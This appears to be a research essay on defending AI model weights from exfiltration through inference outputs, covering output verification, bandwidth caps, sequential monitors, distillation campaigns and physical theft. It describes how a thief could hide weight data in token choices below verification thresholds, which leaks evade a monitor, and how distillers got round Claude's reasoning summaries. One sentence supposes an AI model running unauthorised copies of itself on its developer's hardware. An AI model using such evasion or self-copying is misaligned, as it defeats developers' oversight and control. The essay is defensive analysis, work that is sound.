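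Choosing a different token changes the rest of the answer, and some continuations have more near-ties than others. The formula therefore gives a strict limit only if the operator uses the continuation with the largest sum. An average over honest answers is an estimate, and a thief who can steer the text may be able to exceed it.

### The measured result

Rinberg and colleagues estimated this quantity for four open models with roughly 3 to 30 billion parameters. They took 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations and generated up to 500 tokens for each. They then counted the tokens that the verification server would have accepted, rather than building an attack and testing whether the server caught it, so the result does not depend on how clever any particular attacker is.

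The likelihood score alone did not work well enough because it gave the worst possible score to about 0.1% of honest tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model. The researchers also used each token's rank by the model's own score, before any random numbers were applied, because honest tokens nearly always ranked in the top 16 or so.

| Label | Test | Most data one token can carry |
|---|---|---|
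| Safe | Likelihood above the threshold | log<sub>2</sub> of the number of acceptable tokens |
| Suspicious | Likelihood too low, but the rank is within the cutoff | 3 bits, for a cutoff of 8 |
| Dangerous | Likelihood too low and the rank is beyond the cutoff | About 17 bits |

With a cutoff of 8, a thief could hide less than 0.5% of the maximum information in the outputs of Qwen3-30B-A3B. That is 0.086 bits per token, or 69 bits in an 800-token answer. The 200-day estimate given at the start is based on this rate.

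The slowdown depends on what customers ask. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, reports that an attacker who also chose the prompts cut it from about 200 times to between 60 and 118 times. Rinberg and colleagues had listed this possibility as an open question. The lower figures are safer for planning because a thief with fake customer accounts can write their own prompts.

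Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens weakened the check slightly. The experiments did not cover speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for the larger model to check. Some versions accept any drafted token that is likely enough, which would leave more room for hidden data unless the verification server also replays the drafting. The largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model, and the method covers only text.

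### The false-positive rate

The paper gives two different false-positive rates for the same result. In the abstract, the rate is less than 10<sup>−2</sup>, or one token in 100, but in the list of contributions it is 10<sup>−2</sup> percent, or one in 10,000.

The second figure is almost certainly the intended one. The graphs show the false-positive rate in percent, so 10<sup>−2</sup> on the axis means 0.01%, and the abstract has probably dropped the percent sign. The researchers also treated the worst-scoring 0.1% of honest tokens as a problem to solve, which they would hardly have done if they were willing to flag 1%. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a design for monitoring everything that enters and leaves a data centre, also cites the rate as 10<sup>−4</sup>, or 0.01%.

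A later experiment by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They applied the three labels to honest answers from Llama-3.2-3B and raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. They drew 1,000 streams of 250 answers each from a pool of 250, and 98.4% of the streams set off the alarm. This is about the share expected if four answers in the pool contained a dangerous token. The pool held 52,367 tokens, so the rate was roughly one dangerous token in 13,000.

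At one false alarm per 100 tokens, almost every 800-token answer would contain at least one, compared with about 8% of answers at one per 10,000. Even the lower rate would produce too many alarms for people to investigate them all. By the estimate used earlier, OpenAI's API probably generated about 2.2 trillion tokens a day in March 2026. Checking 1% of them at that rate would produce 2.2 million false alarms a day.

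### Combining weak evidence

An operator therefore has to add up evidence from many answers before raising an alarm. Rinberg and colleagues left open how to do this, because the right way depends on whether the thief is using one account, one chip or the whole service.

Karvonen and colleagues showed that averaging can work well against ordinary faults. They generated about a million tokens in each of nine configurations of three models, some correct and some faulty, and averaged the gap over batches of tokens. With batches of 300 tokens, they could tell almost perfectly whether a server had secretly rounded the model's weights to 4 bits. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits, usually took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

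Their results also show that tolerating varied hardware makes the check less sensitive. When they treated several types of chip and configuration as equally honest, the average gap no longer reliably revealed a small change in the randomness of Qwen3-30B-A3B's sampling. When the verification server used the same hardware and software as the server it was checking, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. A developer that runs its model on several kinds of chip would need a matching verification server for each, or would have to accept larger differences, which would make it easier for a thief to hide data in the outputs.

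The check depends on knowing the seed. Karvonen and colleagues also tried a test that ignores the seed and measures only the text's average probability. A dishonest provider could defeat that test by adjusting the randomness of its sampling until the average looked right. Another of their methods compares fingerprints of the model's internal calculations and can detect 4-bit rounding from two tokens. It would be little use against hidden data, because a thief could write any text, run the real model over it and produce a valid fingerprint.

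Unlike a faulty server, a thief will try to look normal. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this case with a sequential test, which keeps a running score of the evidence that a server is dishonest. The score starts at 1. After each answer, the monitor multiplies it by a number above 1 if the answer contains an unusual mismatch, and by a number no greater than 1 if it doesn't. The researchers set these numbers so that the score does not grow on average when traffic is honest. The monitor raises the alarm if the score reaches 200. Honest traffic has at most a 0.5% chance of ever causing this, just as a gambler who starts with $1 in a fair game has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200. Allowing another 0.5% for calibration errors gives a total false-alarm risk of 1%, however long the monitor runs.

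| Attack | Sequential test | Alarm at the first dangerous token |
|---|---|---|
| Thief does not know the seed | Caught every time, typically within 6 to 14 answers | Never caught |
| Thief knows the seed, Qwen3-32B, 0.026 bits per token | Caught every time, typically after 85 answers | Alarm always sounds |
| Thief knows the seed, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 0.030 bits per token | Never caught within 250 answers | Alarm always sounds |
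| No theft | No false alarms | Alarm sounds in 98% to 100% of streams |

The simple alarm is useless because it goes off on honest traffic and misses the cruder attack. The sequential test is much better, but it still missed some slow leaks by thieves who knew the seed. Leaks were easier to hide in the output of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about three times as many honest mismatches as Qwen3-32B. At 0.030 bits per token, a thief would need about 570 days to take 1 TB from a service that sends 1 TB a day. That would rarely be worth the trouble, but a copy compressed to a sixteenth of the size would take only 35 days.

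The guarantee against false alarms also requires that the prompts, model and hardware stay the same as when the operator calibrated the test, and that the server was honest at that time. A real service might struggle to meet these conditions. Each new model version or change in what customers ask may require recalibration.

### Three theorems

Rinberg and colleagues also prove limits on what a thief can hide. The proofs support the method less strongly than the experiments do, and one contains a mistake.

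Theorem 5.1 is the most general. It concerns a rule that flags an answer if the tokens, given the seed, are more surprising than τ bits each on average. For an answer of ℓ tokens and a vocabulary of V entries, the theorem states that

**hidden data ≤ ℓ × τ bits**

**chance of flagging an honest answer ≤ V<sup>ℓ</sup> × 2<sup>−ℓτ</sup>**

The first limit follows from the same counting argument as the limit for text filters. The second limit is on a probability, so it is informative only when it is less than 1, which requires τ to be greater than log<sub>2</sub> V. Qwen3's vocabulary has 151,936 entries, so τ would have to exceed 17.2 bits. No token can carry more than that, so the first limit would rule nothing out. At a useful threshold of 0.1 bits, the second limit for a ten-token answer is 2<sup>171</sup>, which doesn't constrain the probability. No value of τ makes both limits informative.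 The limit on hidden data is still correct, but how many honest answers a strict threshold would flag can only be found by measurement.

Theorems 5.2 and 5.3 cover an accomplice who does not know the seed. They assume that the verification server allows q tokens at a random fraction p of positions and only one token at the rest. The researchers suggest p = 0.02 and q = 2, based on their experiments.

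Theorem 5.3 then limits hidden data to (p + δ) × log<sub>2</sub> q bits per token, or 0.02 plus a small margin δ. The margin is needed because a thief can try several drafts and send the one with the most near-ties. For a single answer, the margin may not be so small. An 800-token draft has 16 near-ties on average, but about one draft in 30 would have 24 or more, which is at least 50% above the average. The theorem therefore requires that the thief can examine only a limited number of drafts. The paper suggests enforcing this limit by making the server send tokens at some minimum speed.

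Theorem 5.2 has stricter conditions. The thief must commit to each token before receiving the random numbers for the next, so there is no chance to plan ahead. That ought to give a tighter limit, and the paper describes it as very strong. But the printed formula is

**log<sub>2</sub> q − h(1 − p) − (1 − p) × log<sub>2</sub>(q − 1)**

where h(x) = −x log<sub>2</sub> x − (1 − x) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − x). With the suggested values, it gives 1 − 0.14 − 0 = 0.86 bits per token, which is 43 times looser than 0.02. The version revised in March 2026 still contains this formula.

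The formula is a standard one for a noisy channel, but the paper puts the wrong number into it. The formula needs the probability that a symbol arrives wrong, and the paper uses 1 − p, or 98%, which is the share of tokens that the seed determines. A channel that is wrong 98% of the time would carry a lot of information, because the receiver could reverse every bit. But with two possibilities, a token determined by the seed matches what the thief wanted half the time by chance, so the true error rate is 49%. The formula then gives 1 − h(0.49), or about 0.0003 bits per token.

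The table compares these limits for a service that sends 1 TB of tokens a day at 17.2 bits each.

| Basis of the limit | Bits per token | Time to steal 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| No verification | 17.2 | 1 day |
| Theorem 5.2 as printed | 0.86 | 20 days |
| Measured on Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.086 | 200 days |
| Theorem 5.3, without its margin | 0.02 | 860 days |
| Theorem 5.2, corrected | 0.0003 | About 160 years |

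An operator should not rely on the last two rows, because they assume that near-ties occur independently at a fixed rate. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might cluster near-ties or find prompts that produce more of them. The best available estimate is the measured figure, reduced by a factor of two or three to account for prompts the attacker has chosen.

### What the verification server depends on

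The thief must not control the verification server, which has to run the right model and software. It can be slower than the servers it checks, so the operator can run it on separate, simpler and better protected equipment. If the thief may already have altered the current software, the operator can compare its answers with those of a version from before the break-in.

The records must match what was sent. If a compromised server could write its own log, it could record a genuine answer and send a different one. The gateway also has to reject any outgoing message without a matching prompt. The thief must not be able to predict which records the operator will check, or they could send the weights out in the others.

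A thief who can choose the seeds may be able to find some whose correctly generated answers happen to carry the data they want to steal, and the verification server would not detect it. The paper is inconsistent about this. Its threat model lets outside attackers choose the seeds, while an appendix requires a trusted generator that nobody can influence, which is the better rule. Results from Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues show that keeping the seeds secret from the inference server would also help, but this requires moving the final choice of token to a separate trusted component.

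The verification server holds a copy of the weights, so an attacker could steal them from there too. But the server has little to send. A million one-bit verdicts a day come to 125 KB, so it can have a far lower outbound bandwidth cap than any server that answers customers.

Verification also does not limit signals outside the text, such as the timing of messages. Some of these signals are too slow to be useful for stealing weights. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* considers a server that fakes a crash partway through an answer and encodes data in the point where it stops. At the normal failure rate of a cluster of 200,000 chips, this would leak about 1,000 bits a day.

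### Why the delays do not multiply

Verification limits how much data a thief can hide in each token, so the total still depends on how many tokens the service produces. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* rounds the measured leak up to 0.1 bits per token and assumes 200,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second. Hidden data could then leave at 40 megabits per second, and a thief could take 1 TB in under three days. This is a worst case, with every chip fully occupied and the thief in control of every answer, but it shows that verification may not be enough without a cap on output volume.

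The same work suggests removing the rounding differences. Many inference systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. DeepSeek has also published software that keeps results the same however the server groups its requests, apparently with little loss of speed. If the verification server could reproduce every calculation exactly, it would not have to allow for near-ties, and there would be almost nowhere in the text to hide data.

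A bandwidth cap is also necessary because verification, as usually proposed, happens after the answers have been sent. Verification restrains a thief who wants to stay unnoticed, but one who doesn't care about setting off alarms can use every byte the cap allows until someone cuts the connection.

The table adds verification to the earlier example of a 1 TB model that a thief can compress to 62.5 GB. The service produces 1 TB of text a day. In the second row, the operator compresses each day's text to 90 GB.

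| Cap | Ignores alarms, full file | Ignores alarms, compressed copy | Avoids alarms, full file | Avoids alarms, compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB a day | 1 day | 1.5 hours | 200 days | 12.5 days |
| 90 GB a day | 11 days | 17 hours | 200 days | 12.5 days |

The 11-fold gain from compressing the answers and the 200-fold gain from verification apply to different thieves, so they cannot be multiplied to give a theft time of 2,200 days. Verification slows only a thief who avoids alarms. Compressing the answers does not slow that thief, because exact compression preserves every word and therefore everything hidden in the choice of words. The operator has to plan for whichever thief finishes first, unless it can respond to an alarm in time. With the lower cap, it has 17 hours to respond before the compressed copy is complete.

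Verification could slow both thieves if the operator withheld every answer until it passed. Rinberg and colleagues mention this option, in which the service regenerates any answer that fails. The 0.5% limit would then apply to everyone and act as a second, much tighter cap. But the operator would have to check all the traffic instead of a sample, and customers could not see any of an answer until the verification server had approved it. At one false alarm per 10,000 tokens, the service would have to regenerate about 8% of 800-token answers. The paper also suggests a less demanding compromise, which is to reduce the output allowance of any account or chip that produces too many suspicious tokens.

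## What the delay is worth, and which thefts avoid the cap

Slowing a theft helps only if someone stops it in time, or if the model loses its value before the thief has a usable copy. Rinberg and colleagues therefore sort thefts by speed. A fast theft is over before people can intervene. Their example is an attacker who breaks into 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. An intermediate theft lasts days or weeks, which gives a security team time to find and stop it. A slow theft takes months or years, and the model may be obsolete by the time it ends.

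A bandwidth cap alone mostly turns fast thefts into intermediate ones. Making them slow also requires monitoring, because a thief who has to avoid alarms must send much less data than the cap allows. The cutoff for a fast theft depends on how quickly the operator can respond, and the cutoff for a slow one depends on how quickly other models catch up.

Criminals already carry out fast data thefts about as large as a theft of model weights would be. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who used Claude to break into companies and took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider. In another break-in, they began taking data in bulk within hours of first getting access. They wanted customer records, but a network that lets out a terabyte of data would also let out model weights of that size.

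### The odds of finishing

Brown and colleagues add a chance of success to the formula for exfiltration time given at the start:

**T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)**

**chance of success = (1 − p)<sup>T</sup>**

T is in days. The second formula assumes that the defender has the same chance, p, of detecting the thief each day, and that detection ends the theft. The inputs are loosely based on GPT-4.

| Term | Meaning | Value used |
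|---|---|---|
| M | Size of the model | 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, or 3.6 TB |
| c | Compressed size divided by original size | 1/32, or half a bit per parameter |
| E | Data sent to each user per day | 240,000 bits for ten pages of text |
| N | Accounts the thief controls | 200,000, which is 0.2% of 100 million daily users |
| s | Share of the output that can carry hidden data | 0.1 |
| p | Chance of detection per day | 0.1% |

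With text only, the thief collects 240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1 = 4.8 billion bits a day, or 600 MB. At that rate, the full 3.6 TB takes 6,000 days and the compressed copy takes 188. The theft takes far less time if users also receive pictures, sound and video.

| What each user receives per day | Full file | Compressed copy | Compressed copy succeeds, p = 0.1% | Compressed copy succeeds, p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
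| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days | 83% | 15% |
| Also one image | 118 days | 3.7 days | 99.6% | 96% |
| Also 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Also 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

An attempt to take the full file through text alone would succeed about one time in 400, even at the lower detection rate.

These times are much longer than Rinberg's estimate of one day for a 1 TB model because Brown and colleagues assume that the thief receives only 0.2% of the traffic and can use only a tenth of that. The two services themselves are similar. The one Brown and colleagues describe sends 3 TB of text a day, so a thief who could use all of it would have the full file in 1.2 days. An attacker who could intercept and decrypt the traffic after it left the data centre would not need customer accounts and would finish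 far sooner.

An attacker doesn't need 200,000 fake accounts if each account collects more data, because the formula multiplies the number of accounts by the data per account. Anthropic reports that the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 3 million exchanges with Claude in a single day. If each answer was 800 tokens long, those accounts received about 9.6 GB of text, compared with 6 GB for all 200,000 accounts in Brown and colleagues' example. Alibaba was copying Claude's answers and had not broken into the servers, but the case shows that a well-funded group can collect this much text, at least for a while.

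The 10% that Brown and colleagues assume for s is also out of date for a service that verifies its outputs. One model's measured leak was 0.086 bits per token, about 0.3% of the token's size as text. At 0.3%, the 188-day theft would take about 19 years. Nobody has measured the equivalent leak for images or audio.

### Why a constant chance of detection is wrong

If p is constant, the thief should always go faster. Doubling the number of accounts halves the time and so raises the chance of success, however much attention the extra accounts attract. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the effect of this attention.

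A more realistic p would have a constant part, for being inside the system at all, and a part that rises with the thief's activity. Suppose, for illustration, that each part is 0.1% a day at 200,000 accounts and the second grows with the square of the number of accounts.

| Accounts | Days to send the compressed copy | Success if p is always 0.1% | Success if p rises with activity |
|---|---|---|---|
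| 100,000 | 375 | 69% | 63% |
| 200,000 | 188 | 83% | 69% |
| 400,000 | 94 | 91% | 63% |

The thief's risk is now lowest at one particular speed. A cap above that speed doesn't slow a careful thief, though it still stops a reckless one from finishing in minutes. A cap below it makes the careful thief stay longer than they would like.

This result depends on the second part of the risk rising with the square of activity. If it rose only in proportion to activity, a thief who went twice as fast would run twice the risk for half as long, so that part of the total risk would be the same at any speed. The thief would then do best to go as fast as the cap allowed. Nobody has published data on which relationship is closer to the truth for a model service.

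Assuming that detection ends the theft also overstates the defender's chances. Someone has to read the alarm, decide that it is real and get permission to disconnect a service that customers are paying for. If that takes two days, a thief who needs 3.7 days has to stay hidden for only the first 1.7, and one who needs less than two days will finish even if detected immediately.

Throwing the thief out also doesn't recover the data already stolen. If 60% of the compressed copy has left, the thief needs only the other 40% on the next attempt, unless the operator has changed the model so much that the two parts no longer work together. It would be prudent to keep including the stolen bytes in the model's outbound total for as long as the model is worth stealing.

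### Would customers notice?

A reader of Rinberg's post on text compression raised the problem that someone would surely notice if a thief used the entire allowance for a day.

Rinberg agreed that someone would. He doubted that a thief would take over all the traffic, and suggested scaling the estimate to whatever share seems realistic, so that a thief who takes over a tenth of the traffic needs ten times as long. His main reply was that a cap is a backstop that holds even if every other alarm fails. The longer it delays a theft, the more slack the security team has. He also valued its simplicity, since an engineer should be able to check a limiter that takes fewer than 200 lines of code.

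The objection is a point in favour of caps, because under a tight cap the thief's data competes with customers' answers for bandwidth, and customer complaints then serve as a rough warning of theft. On an uncapped link with plenty of spare bandwidth, customers would not notice the theft.

Relying on that alarm would be unwise, though. The 62.5 GB copy from the earlier examples takes only an hour and a half to send at 1 TB a day, and engineers could easily spend that long looking for an ordinary fault. A thief who used a tenth of the allowance would need 15 hours, but customers might notice only slightly slower answers. A better alarm would compare the bytes sent out with the number of tokens the service delivered, and go off when the two stop matching.

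### How long intruders stay hidden

Published figures on real break-ins give some idea of p. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The median intruder went undetected for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got jobs as remote IT staff. Intruders who used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor for network equipment, stayed for nearly 400 days.

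If the chance of detection is the same each day, a median converts directly into a value of p.

| Median time to detection | Equivalent p | 3.7-day theft succeeds | 188-day theft succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (all intrusions) | 4.8% | 83% | 0.01% |
| 122 days (espionage) | 0.57% | 98% | 34% |
| 400 days (BRICKSTORM, taken as a median) | 0.17% | 99% | 72% |
| 693 days (Brown and colleagues' assumption) | 0.1% | Over 99% | 83% |

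Brown and colleagues' 0.1% is therefore pessimistic even for the stealthiest spies, and their text-only theft is less likely to succeed than they suggest. But no plausible value of p makes a theft that takes under four days much less likely to succeed. To catch a thief that quick, the operator needs an alarm designed for this particular theft.

The figures could be too high or too low for weight theft. An AI developer's inference servers do one predictable job, so they should be easier to watch than an ordinary office network. But Mandiant can count only intrusions that somebody eventually found. Organisations discovered the intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, and an outsider told them in the rest. Sometimes that outsider is a criminal demanding money, but a spy stealing weights has no reason to get in touch.

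Kutscher reports that the spies prefer to break into and hide in routers and other network devices, because the usual security software doesn't run on them. If an operator enforces the cap with a setting on an ordinary router, the limiter itself is exposed to the same attack.

He also points out that many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so after a 400-day intrusion they can't tell what was lost. A daily total of outbound bytes takes up almost no space, so an operator can keep it forever and use it to work out the most that could have been stolen.

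### How quickly a stolen model loses its lead

A model is worth stealing only while it is better than those anyone can download for free. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 were on average four months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, a thief who spent 188 days copying a newly released model could download an equally good one for free about two months before the copying finished.

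Other estimates are longer. Cyberattacks are one of the main reasons to steal a model, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry them out. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a gap of 6 to 7 months on its own cyber index. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones.

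The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen. If the true gap is 8 to 10 months, the 188-day theft would leave the thief with an advantage of two to four months.

A defender who wants the delay to outlast the model's value should therefore plan for at least ten months, which is hard to achieve. With verification at the measured rate and 1 TB of output a day, a thief who avoids alarms still gets the 62.5 GB copy in 12.5 days. Stretching that to ten months would require cutting the data a thief can hide in the output by another factor of 24. For now, verification and a cap together delay the theft of a well-compressed copy by days or weeks, and detection and response matter most for delays of that length.

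All these gaps start on the day a closed model is released. A thief can start stealing the weights earlier, while the developer is still testing the model or using it only internally. AISI also warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

Some of the value of stolen weights may never fade, because old weights could still help an attacker look for weaknesses that the developer's newer models share. A short lead may also be worth far more in future than it is today. A thief who took a model close to automating AI research, the main case in the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, could use it to speed up their own research, so even a few weeks could matter.

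### Carrying the weights out of the building

Everything so far assumes that the weights leave over the network. A bandwidth cap has no effect on someone who copies them to a drive and walks out with it. Copying a 3 TB model to a solid-state drive that writes 1 GB per second takes 50 minutes.

Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, up to $1 billion and several years, who may use insiders or break in physically. Their defences include entrances with two sets of doors, a rule that nobody is alone with the equipment, and vetting as close to a government clearance as a private company can get. They are unsure whether this vetting is enough without government help.

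The chips are another weak point. Some can keep data encrypted while they work, but Thiergart and colleagues note that vendors don't claim their commercial products protect against physical attack. A cap also slightly increases the risk of physical theft, because large transfers have to go by courier on drives. The drives are encrypted, so a courier who stole one would also need the key.

RAND's list of attack methods extends to a military takeover. Rinberg has speculated that a cap could help even then, if the chips sat in enclosures that destroyed them when opened. Soldiers who held the building would still have to send the weights out through the slow link, which would give the owner time to retake the building. He added that this was probably wrong in some way, since a state might get past the enclosures. The idea does seem a stretch, because troops who control the site can also replace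 the limiter.

A cap is still useful against physical theft in an indirect way, because it makes the attacker resort to it, as Greenblatt hoped.

### Training a copy on the answers

A rival can copy what a model does without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many prompts, records the answers and trains another model to imitate them. This is a standard way to make small models from large ones, but it becomes a form of theft when someone does it covertly to a competitor's model.

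Anthropic has published counts for several Chinese companies that it says did this to Claude in 2026. The last column assumes answers of 800 tokens. Many would have been longer, since the companies particularly wanted Claude's step-by-step reasoning.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Approximate text received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 483 GB |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 74 GB |
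| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 39 GB |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 11 GB |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 1.3 GB |

These accusations come from a competitor, but Anthropic says it has high confidence in them. US agencies have made similar ones. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in September named six Chinese firms that they said had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

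A cap does not slow distillation, because the operator has to set it high enough for all its customers. Even Alibaba's campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, comes to only about 5 GB a day on these assumptions. Verification doesn't help either, because the answers are genuine.

Anthropic now limits what Claude sends by having it summarise its reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training and reduces outbound traffic. Claude's API returns a coded reference in place of the full reasoning, so that the service can look up the reasoning later. To get around these measures, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text.

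Distillation is more limited than theft of the weights. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memo that distilled copies don't reproduce the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can query. Anthropic saw no attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public. A cap is therefore most useful for unreleased models, because outsiders can't distill them and they produce so little outbound traffic that the cap can be tight.

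### Using the model where it is

Someone who wants a model's outputs may not need a copy of its weights. Anthropic found that Moonshot had passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. At 800 tokens each, the answers would total less than 1 GB of text. In a separate case, criminals stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

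Both groups used the model as customers do and had to get past the developer's safeguards. An intruder who controls the inference servers could turn those safeguards off. The intruder's prompts and the model's answers would generate far too little traffic for a cap to restrict. The gateway described earlier blocks any answer without a recorded prompt, so it would at least leave evidence of what the intruder had asked.

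A thief who uses the model in place loses access when the operator notices, and heavy use may show up as missing capacity on the operator's chips. But a few days might be enough for a single goal, such as finding a way into a particular government's network. An AI model acting against its developer could likewise run extra copies of itself on the developer's hardware without sending any weights out.

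### Code, keys and know-how

Any bandwidth cap high enough for a service to work will also let small secrets through. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that one group of hackers took more than 50,000 keys, tokens and other secrets from over 400 organisations. If these averaged 100 bytes each, they totalled about 5 MB, which would pass through a cap of 1 TB a day in under half a second.

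Stealing 50 MB of training code would take four seconds. It would take only 43 minutes even at the 50 GB a month that RAND allows at its highest security level.

Code and methods are also found in more places than the weights, and a thief with enough chips to train a model can use them instead. In its study of algorithmic insights, RAND lists 44 ways to steal them and considers them harder to protect than weights because they are so spread out, though it thinks developers can reduce the risk substantially. Former employees are an obvious route. In 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

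### What a state would probably do

For a model that anyone can use, a state would probably start with distillation, because it is cheap, requires no break-in, and has so far brought very light consequences for those caught. Lawfare was unimpressed by the countermeasures the US government proposed in April, which included sharing information and developing best practices. According to CyberScoop, the US agencies now think distillation is a critical part of China's AI industrial policy.

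Attackers can't distill a powerful model that the developer keeps to itself, so their remaining choices are to steal the code, steal the weights or gain a foothold on the servers. A state with plenty of chips might well prefer the code and methods, which are small and would also help it build later models. A state that is short of time would want the weights, because training takes months even with the right code.

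If that state found a data centre with a loose cap or an unmetered exit, it would probably steal the weights over the network, since its hackers can work from their own country and are unlikely to face arrest. A tight cap with good monitoring would make recruiting or planting an employee more attractive, although that takes longer to arrange and exposes someone to arrest.
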